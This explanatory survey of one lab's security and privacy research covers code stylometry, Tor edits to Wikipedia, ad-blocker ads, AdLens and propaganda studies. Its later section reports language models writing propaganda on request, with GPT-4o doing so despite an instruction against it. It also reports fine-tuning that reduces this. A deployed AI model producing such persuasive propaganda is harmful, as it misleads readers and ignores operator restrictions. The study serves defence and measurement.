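Aylin Caliskan, Greenstadt, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and their co-authors used three kinds of clues in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015):

- **Layout** covers spacing, indentation and the position of brackets. The second programmer puts the opening bracket on its own line and leaves out most spaces.
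- **Word choice** includes names and keywords, such as "sum" or "s" and "for" or "while".
- **Syntax trees** show how the parts of a program fit together. Each point in the tree stands for a construct in the language, as *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (2026) defines it. The first function's "for" loop has separate branches for the starting value, the test, the step and the action. The second function's "while" loop has only a test and a block of actions.

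A formatting tool can erase the layout, and a programmer can rename "s" in seconds, but neither changes the tree. The programmer would have to restructure the code to do that.

The team tested the method on solutions to Google Code Jam, a programming contest, and identified the right author 98% of the time among 250 programmers and 94% among 1,600. Skilled programmers were easier to identify than less skilled ones, and solutions to hard problems were easier to attribute than solutions to easy ones.

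Contest code made the job easier because each file is complete and has one author, whereas professional programmers edit one another's work and follow house rules on style. The author was also known to be on the program's list. But all contestants solve the same problems, so the program could not identify people by their usual subjects, as it might with essays.

The lab first responded by trying to identify authors from compiled programs, a harder task. Before a computer can run a C program, a compiler translates it into machine instructions, discarding the layout and usually the names, and often rearranging the structure. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2018), Caliskan and colleagues partly reversed this translation and looked for style in what remained. They identified the author 96% of the time among 100 programmers and 83% among 600. Most of this evidence still came from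 Code Jam, but they also tried the method on programs from the code-sharing site GitHub and from a leaked hacker forum.

Edwin Dauber, also a doctoral student, dealt more directly with the objection. He, Greenstadt and their colleagues attributed code fragments from shared open-source projects in *Git Blame Who?* (short version 2018, full version 2019). Many fragments were only a few lines long and would not run alone. Accuracy for a single fragment among 104 programmers was about 50% or 60%, depending on how the team averaged the results. It rose considerably when they combined many fragments from one account.

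They also addressed cases where the true author is not on the list of candidates. An analyst can check how often the program was right at each level of confidence, then choose a cut-off and reject weaker matches. This removes many false matches for work by people not on the list, but also some correct ones. Contest results therefore overstate how well the method identifies the author of one small change, but an anonymous account with a long history is much easier to identify.

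Programmers have few good ways to hide their authorship of code. In *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (2022), researchers outside the lab proved that no general procedure can guarantee a program's anonymity among a chosen number of authors. None of the practical techniques they tested protected well enough against someone who knew the code had been disguised.

Caliskan went on to Princeton as a postdoctoral researcher and later joined the University of Washington, where she studies bias in AI. Dauber became an assistant professor at Widener University in Pennsylvania.

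### The anonymous op-ed

In September 2018 the *New York Times* published an anonymous opinion piece by a senior Trump administration official who claimed to be resisting the president from within. The next day, the Associated Press quoted Greenstadt in a story about using style analysis to identify the writer, according to Drexel News' *Word detectives* (2018).

Her lab's results show why that would have been difficult. An analyst would have needed writing by every plausible official, preferably opinion pieces, because accuracy falls sharply when the samples are a different kind of writing. Officials' speeches and statements are poor samples because aides often write them, and newspaper editors may have changed the piece. The writer could also have planted false clues. Amateur sleuths pointed to Vice President Mike Pence because the piece contained "lodestar", a word he often used. In 2020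 Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security, said he had written it.

### What language models have changed

The Drexel researchers chose by hand what their programs should measure, whereas a language model can learn an author's habits directly from text. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model on the work of each of eight novelists, then tested how well each model predicted a book it had not seen. The model trained on a book's own author always predicted it best, so the method identified authors with 100% accuracy. When the team replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, the models reliably distinguished only three of the eight novelists.

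This method needs far more text than an investigator is likely to have. Each model was trained on about 643,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Brennan's participants supplied about 6,500 words each. Eight famous novelists are also easier to tell apart than 40 people writing reports.

The system in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) identified, with about 95% accuracy, which of five language models had written a C program. If a programmer describes a task and a model writes the solution, the syntax tree may reflect the model's style more than the person's, which would weaken the main clue in the 2015 study.

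Disguise has become much easier because a writer can ask a language model to rephrase a whole page without having to count letters, and the result is unlikely to be as garbled as the translations of 2012. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026) applies the same approach to code, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But a rephrased text can still keep the writer's favourite arguments, examples and order of ideas. The writer also cannot tell by reading it whether an attribution program would still identify them, so it remains useful to measure the text again after each change, as Anonymouth does.

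## Research at NYU Tandon: Wikipedia, advertising and language models

Much of Greenstadt's work since she moved to New York examines what happens to people who use privacy tools, first on Wikipedia and then in online advertising. Tools that hide an internet address or writing style help people only if websites accept visitors who use them, and many websites do not. She has also studied how well language models detect propaganda and how readily they write it.

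### Editing Wikipedia through Tor

Wikipedia lets people edit without an account, but it has tried to block Tor users from editing since 2005 because many of its volunteers associate the network with vandalism. When the block works, nobody can see what Wikipedia loses, because the edits are never made. Greenstadt began working on anonymity and Wikipedia with Andrea Forte at Drexel. They continued the work with Benjamin Mako Hill and Kaylea Champion of the University of Washington and Chau Tran, a student at NYU.

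In *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019), Tran, Hill and colleagues found 11,363 edits that Tor users had made to the English Wikipedia between 2007 and March 2018 despite the block. Wikipedia publicly credits an edit made without an account to the editor's internet address. For a Tor user, this is the address of the last relay in the chain, called the exit node. Tor keeps public records of its exit nodes, so the team could check whether each edit came from an address that was an exit node at the time. They could not find edits by logged-in Tor users, because Wikipedia keeps those addresses private.

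Faults in the blocking software explain most of the gaps. From 2008 Wikipedia used TorBlock, which looked up the current list of Tor exit nodes. A node that shut down abruptly and later returned could be missing from the list for some time, during which its users could edit. One administrator wrote a bot to catch these nodes, and it issued 32,123 bans between 2010 and 2014. After 2013 only 562 edits got through. Fewer than 2% of all bans on Tor addresses cited vandalism, while 77% mentioned Tor.

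The team compared the Tor edits with equal numbers of edits made in the same months by three other groups: people without accounts using ordinary connections, people making the first edit from a new account, and registered users who had edited before.

| | Tor users | No account | First edit | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article edits that others undid | 41.1% | 30.3% | 35.2% | 5.5% |
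| Attempts to undo someone else's edit that lasted | 29.4% | 70.8% | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| All other edits that lasted | 63.8% | 70.9% | 64.7% | 96.9% |
| Edits that human readers judged not damaging | 70.1% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 92.7% |

Tor users did worst on the usual measure of quality, how often other editors undo a change. Much of the gap came from arguments, in which Tor users often undid other people's work and their reversals rarely lasted. Their other edits lasted about as often as those of newcomers. Wikipedia forbids anyone to undo edits to the same page more than three times in 24 hours. The team found 30 clear violations from single Tor addresses, and 102 possible ones when they allowed for people switching addresses. They found 13 in the three other groups combined.

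Some editors may also have undone good work because it came through Tor. Only 7.6% of the reversals with a stated reason mentioned Tor, bans or something similar, but more than half of all reversals had no stated reason. Four people therefore read a sample of edits from every group without seeing who had made them. They judged the Tor edits about as good as those by other people without accounts, and slightly better than first edits. Tor users also added more lasting text per edit on average than either group, though a few very large contributions raised that figure.

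Tor users were more likely than the others to edit articles on politics, technology and religion, and less likely to edit articles on sport. This fits the idea that people seek anonymity for sensitive subjects. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) sorts the Tor edits into seven broad groups. It concludes that many of the edits followed Wikipedia's norms, but that a lack of trust promoted disorder in several places.

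Many Tor users probably gave up after the first refusal, so the people who got through were not a random sample. Those who kept trying new relays could include committed activists and banned editors with a grudge, and nobody knows who would edit if Wikipedia lifted the block. Tran and colleagues still thought the potential value of letting Tor users contribute might exceed the harm. They suggested safeguards, such as systems that let a website ban an anonymous user without learning who it is.

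### Recognising repeat abusers

Banned users can also return under a new name without Tor, and their writing style may identify them. In *Using Authorship Verification to Mitigate Abuse in Online Communities*, Weerasinghe, Singh and Greenstadt (2022) tested a program that judges whether two texts share an author. It measures habits such as punctuation and the use of function words, and learns which differences matter. With 40 Reddit comments from each account, it gave a pair of accounts with the same author a higher score than a pair with different authors about 95% of the time. That is not accurate enough to search a whole website. When only 1% of the pairs in a test really matched, about 85% of the matches it reported at its standard setting were wrong, even with more text. The team therefore recommended it for accounts already under suspicion. They applied it to 28 accounts that Reddit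 had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, and found that the style varied so much within each account that several people had probably shared it. They did not test the program on Wikipedia or on writers who disguise their style.

Greenstadt has also studied communities that organise abuse. Her NYU student Kejsi Take led *Stoking the Flames*. Greenstadt worked with Damon McCoy and a group at Cornell on the study of intimate partner surveillance.

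### The ads that an ad blocker allows

Ritik Roongta, a doctoral student at NYU, leads the lab's work on advertising. For a study presented in July 2024, he, Greenstadt and their colleagues analysed more than 40,000 user reviews of seven Chrome extensions that block ads or trackers. The team turned the users' concerns into 14 measures. Earlier researchers had thoroughly covered only four of these and had overlooked others, such as memory use and the chance that a website will detect the ad blocker. The team then tested the extensions on more than 1,500 websites. According to NYU Tandon, uBlock Origin used the computer's resources efficiently, while most of the others, including Adblock Plus, noticeably slowed the computer.

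Adblock Plus has an Acceptable Ads programme, on by default, that allows ads that meet rules on size, position and labelling. Larger companies pay a fee to take part. The rules are mostly about how an ad looks. In *Sheep’s clothing, wolfish impact*, Roongta, Jose and colleagues (2025) examined what the allowed ads contained.

In October 2024 the team sent automated browsers, with and without Adblock Plus, to pages from 1,500 websites, half of which belonged to the programme. Some browsers appeared as logged-out visitors in the United States or Germany, and others used American Google accounts with a stated age of 25 or 16. The team collected about 18,000 usable ads and picked 1,200 at random. Four trained student researchers labelled each of these. An ad counted as problematic if at least two of them found the same fault, such as an unproven health claim, a fake close button or a gambling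 promotion shown to a minor.

| Visitor | Problematic ads without Adblock Plus | With Adblock Plus | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, not logged in | 23% | 40% | 17.6 |
| Germany, not logged in | 34% | 39% | 5.3 (not statistically significant) |
| United States, aged 25 | 35% | 44% | 9.6 |
| United States, aged 16 | 26% | 47% | 21.8 |

The four rises average 13.6 percentage points. The paper and NYU Tandon both describe this as 13.6% more problematic ads, which understates the change, because the share rose by nearly half, from about 29% to about 43%.

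However, pages showed fewer ads in total when Adblock Plus was on, so a larger share of problematic ads does not necessarily mean that users saw more of them.

Roongta and colleagues then looked for the cause among ad exchanges, the automated marketplaces that sell space on websites. The increase came from exchanges that sold ads whether or not Adblock Plus was on. Across the 12 most common of these, the share of problematic ads rose from 49% to 67% when it was on, although a language model labelled the ads for this part of the study. Exchanges that appeared only when Adblock Plus was on slightly reduced the share. These results count against a theory the researchers had considered, that strict rules on appearance might put off good advertising networks and leave the worse ones. The theory resembles the lemons argument from Greenstadt's time at Harvard.

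Roongta asked whether exchanges detect people with ad blockers and deliberately send them worse ads. The study shows that these users are treated differently, but it doesn't establish a motive. Reputable advertisers may also bid less for them. Either way, if people with ad blockers receive a recognisable mix of ads, an observer could use that mix to identify them. In NYU Tandon's announcement of the study, which the team presented in July 2025, Greenstadt said that names like "acceptable" ads create "a perception of enhanced user experience, which is not fully realized".

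The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, agreed well with the human labels, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.44 when the team left out the list of keywords that defined each fault. The model still made mistakes that a person would avoid, such as treating an ordinary American Express savings rate as a deceptive claim.

### AdLens

Google's public archive holds more than two billion ads, far too many for people to read or for a large model to examine cheaply. Roongta and Greenstadt built AdLens, a tool to search the archive, with Gunes Acar, Marwan Adnan Darwish and Masoud Poorghaffar Aghdam of Radboud University in the Netherlands. Acar had worked with Greenstadt on the earlier study of onion services. The AdLens paper was on the programme of a computer security conference in The Hague in November 2026.

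The team started with about 189,000 versions of ads for software, and AdLens filtered them in two stages:

1. A quick search compares the wording of each ad with known deceptive tactics and keeps the ads that look similar.
2. A panel of small, freely available language models examines the text and images of those ads and decides whether they are deceptive.

An ad saying that a phone has 33 viruses would resemble known scareware and be sent to the panel, while an ordinary ad for a calendar app probably would not. Screening ads this way saves a great deal of computing. In Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported*, Roongta said that the models finished in less than 12 hours on a processor that cost $1.57 an hour. A small newsroom or consumer group could afford that. But an ad using an unfamiliar trick may never reach the models.

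| Category | Example | Ads found | Impressions in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scareware | A false warning that the device is infected | 238 | More than 16 million |
| Misleading promises | Recovering photos deleted years ago | 3,346 | Nearly 90 million |
| Deceptive design | An ad with little on it but a "Continue" button | 258 | 2.1 million for one ad |

These ads make up about 2% of the software ads that the team screened, not of the whole archive. One ad, which promised to reveal anyone's location from a phone number, ran for more than two years and had 14.5 million impressions.

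An impression is one display of an ad. The totals therefore do not measure how many people saw the ads, since the same person may see an ad many times. They also do not measure how many people clicked, lost money or installed malicious software.

The researchers also reported some of the ads to Google from an account in the European Union, where Google tells people what happened to their reports. Google removed some ads but left others running after agreeing that they broke its rules. In one case, it took down an ad that led to a website linked to malicious software, while 41 other ads for the same site stayed up. Blocking the site itself would stop all of them, but Roongta told Help Net Security that such blocking would need constant updating because the people behind these sites often change where they register them. He also said Google's trust and safety team had not replied to the researchers.

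### Detecting and writing propaganda

Julia Jose, a doctoral student who also worked on the Acceptable Ads study, has led the lab's research on propaganda. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024) tested whether language models could find six techniques in news articles: name-calling, emotionally loaded language, casting doubt, appeals to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation.

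They compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus with a classifier that other researchers had trained on examples of propaganda. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the classifier scored 0.67. GPT-4 scored at most 0.16 and Claude 3 Opus at most 0.14, even after the researchers tried several ways of wording the request. The gap was especially large for flag-waving, where the classifier scored 0.82 and no language model scored above 0.14.

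The people who labelled the articles often disagreed at first about which phrases were propaganda, so some of the models' apparent false alarms may have been propaganda that the labellers missed.

Jose and Greenstadt presented the study in June 2024. In NYU Tandon's announcement, Greenstadt said that there was "a long way to go" before AI could reliably help with this task, and that "for now, human discernment remains crucial" in recognising and countering propaganda in the news. Newer models have since replaced the three she tested, so her comment about AI's ability may no longer hold. Her lab's next study still relied on people to check its automatic detectors.

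In *When Agents Persuade* (March 2026), Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt turned from detecting propaganda to generating it with language models. They took the main claims of 1,000 news articles, on subjects such as Saudi oil production and the Irish border after Brexit, and asked three models to write a propaganda-style article about each. They then tested the results with a detector that classified whole articles as propaganda or not, and with a set of six classifiers, each checking every sentence for one technique. Working with whole sentences instead of exact phrases raised the classifiers' average score from 0.30 to 0.82.

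The detector labelled 99% of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those by Llama 3.1. When the team asked for neutral articles instead, the detector flagged none by GPT-4o, 14% by Llama and 25% by Mistral. All three models used loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving more often than human propagandists did, and GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often.

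Three people from the lab independently checked 200 of Llama's articles, and their judgements closely matched the detector's. They did not check the other two models' articles, so the 99% figures for those models depend on the detector alone. The classifiers for single techniques were less reliable. The flag-waving classifier reacted to phrases like "our state" even in a message about praying after an earthquake, and the team excluded "casting doubt" from the later comparisons because its classifier and the human readers agreed too little.

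The detectors measure style, so they cannot show whether an article would change anyone's mind. Jose and colleagues cited an experiment by other researchers in which 43.5% of people who read propaganda written by GPT-3 agreed with its claim, compared with 24.4% of a control group.

Simply telling a model not to write propaganda did not work. With such an instruction in place, GPT-4o still produced it 99% of the time when a user asked. The team therefore gave Llama 3.1 further training, known as fine-tuning, in three ways:

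- **Supervised fine-tuning** gives the model neutral articles to imitate.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses pairs of articles on the same subject, one neutral and one propagandistic, and trains the model to favour the neutral one.
- **Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO)** combines the two, so the model learns to imitate the neutral article and avoid the other in a single process.

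They then asked each version for propaganda on 250 new subjects.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles labelled as propaganda | Average uses of the techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Two people checked 50 of the ORPO articles without knowing the detector's results. One judged all 50 free of propaganda, and the other judged 49 free of it. This kind of training could help a company that runs a model for the public, but it would not stop a propagandist who downloads the original Llama 3.1 and runs it privately.

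Other models refused the request, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3, although OpenAI's GPT-4o complied. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the study, so its percentages do not describe the models people can use now.

Greenstadt has also studied a less deliberate way for a model to favour a government. Censors delete or alter text, and writers avoid forbidden subjects, so a model that learns from what remains may be less likely to express banned views. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call this censorship bias in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*. Mohamed Ahmed and Jeffrey Knockel work at Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. In its 2025 summary of the paper, Citizen Lab describes the researchers' detector for this bias and warns that models trained on censored text are more likely to give answers that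 match the state's views.
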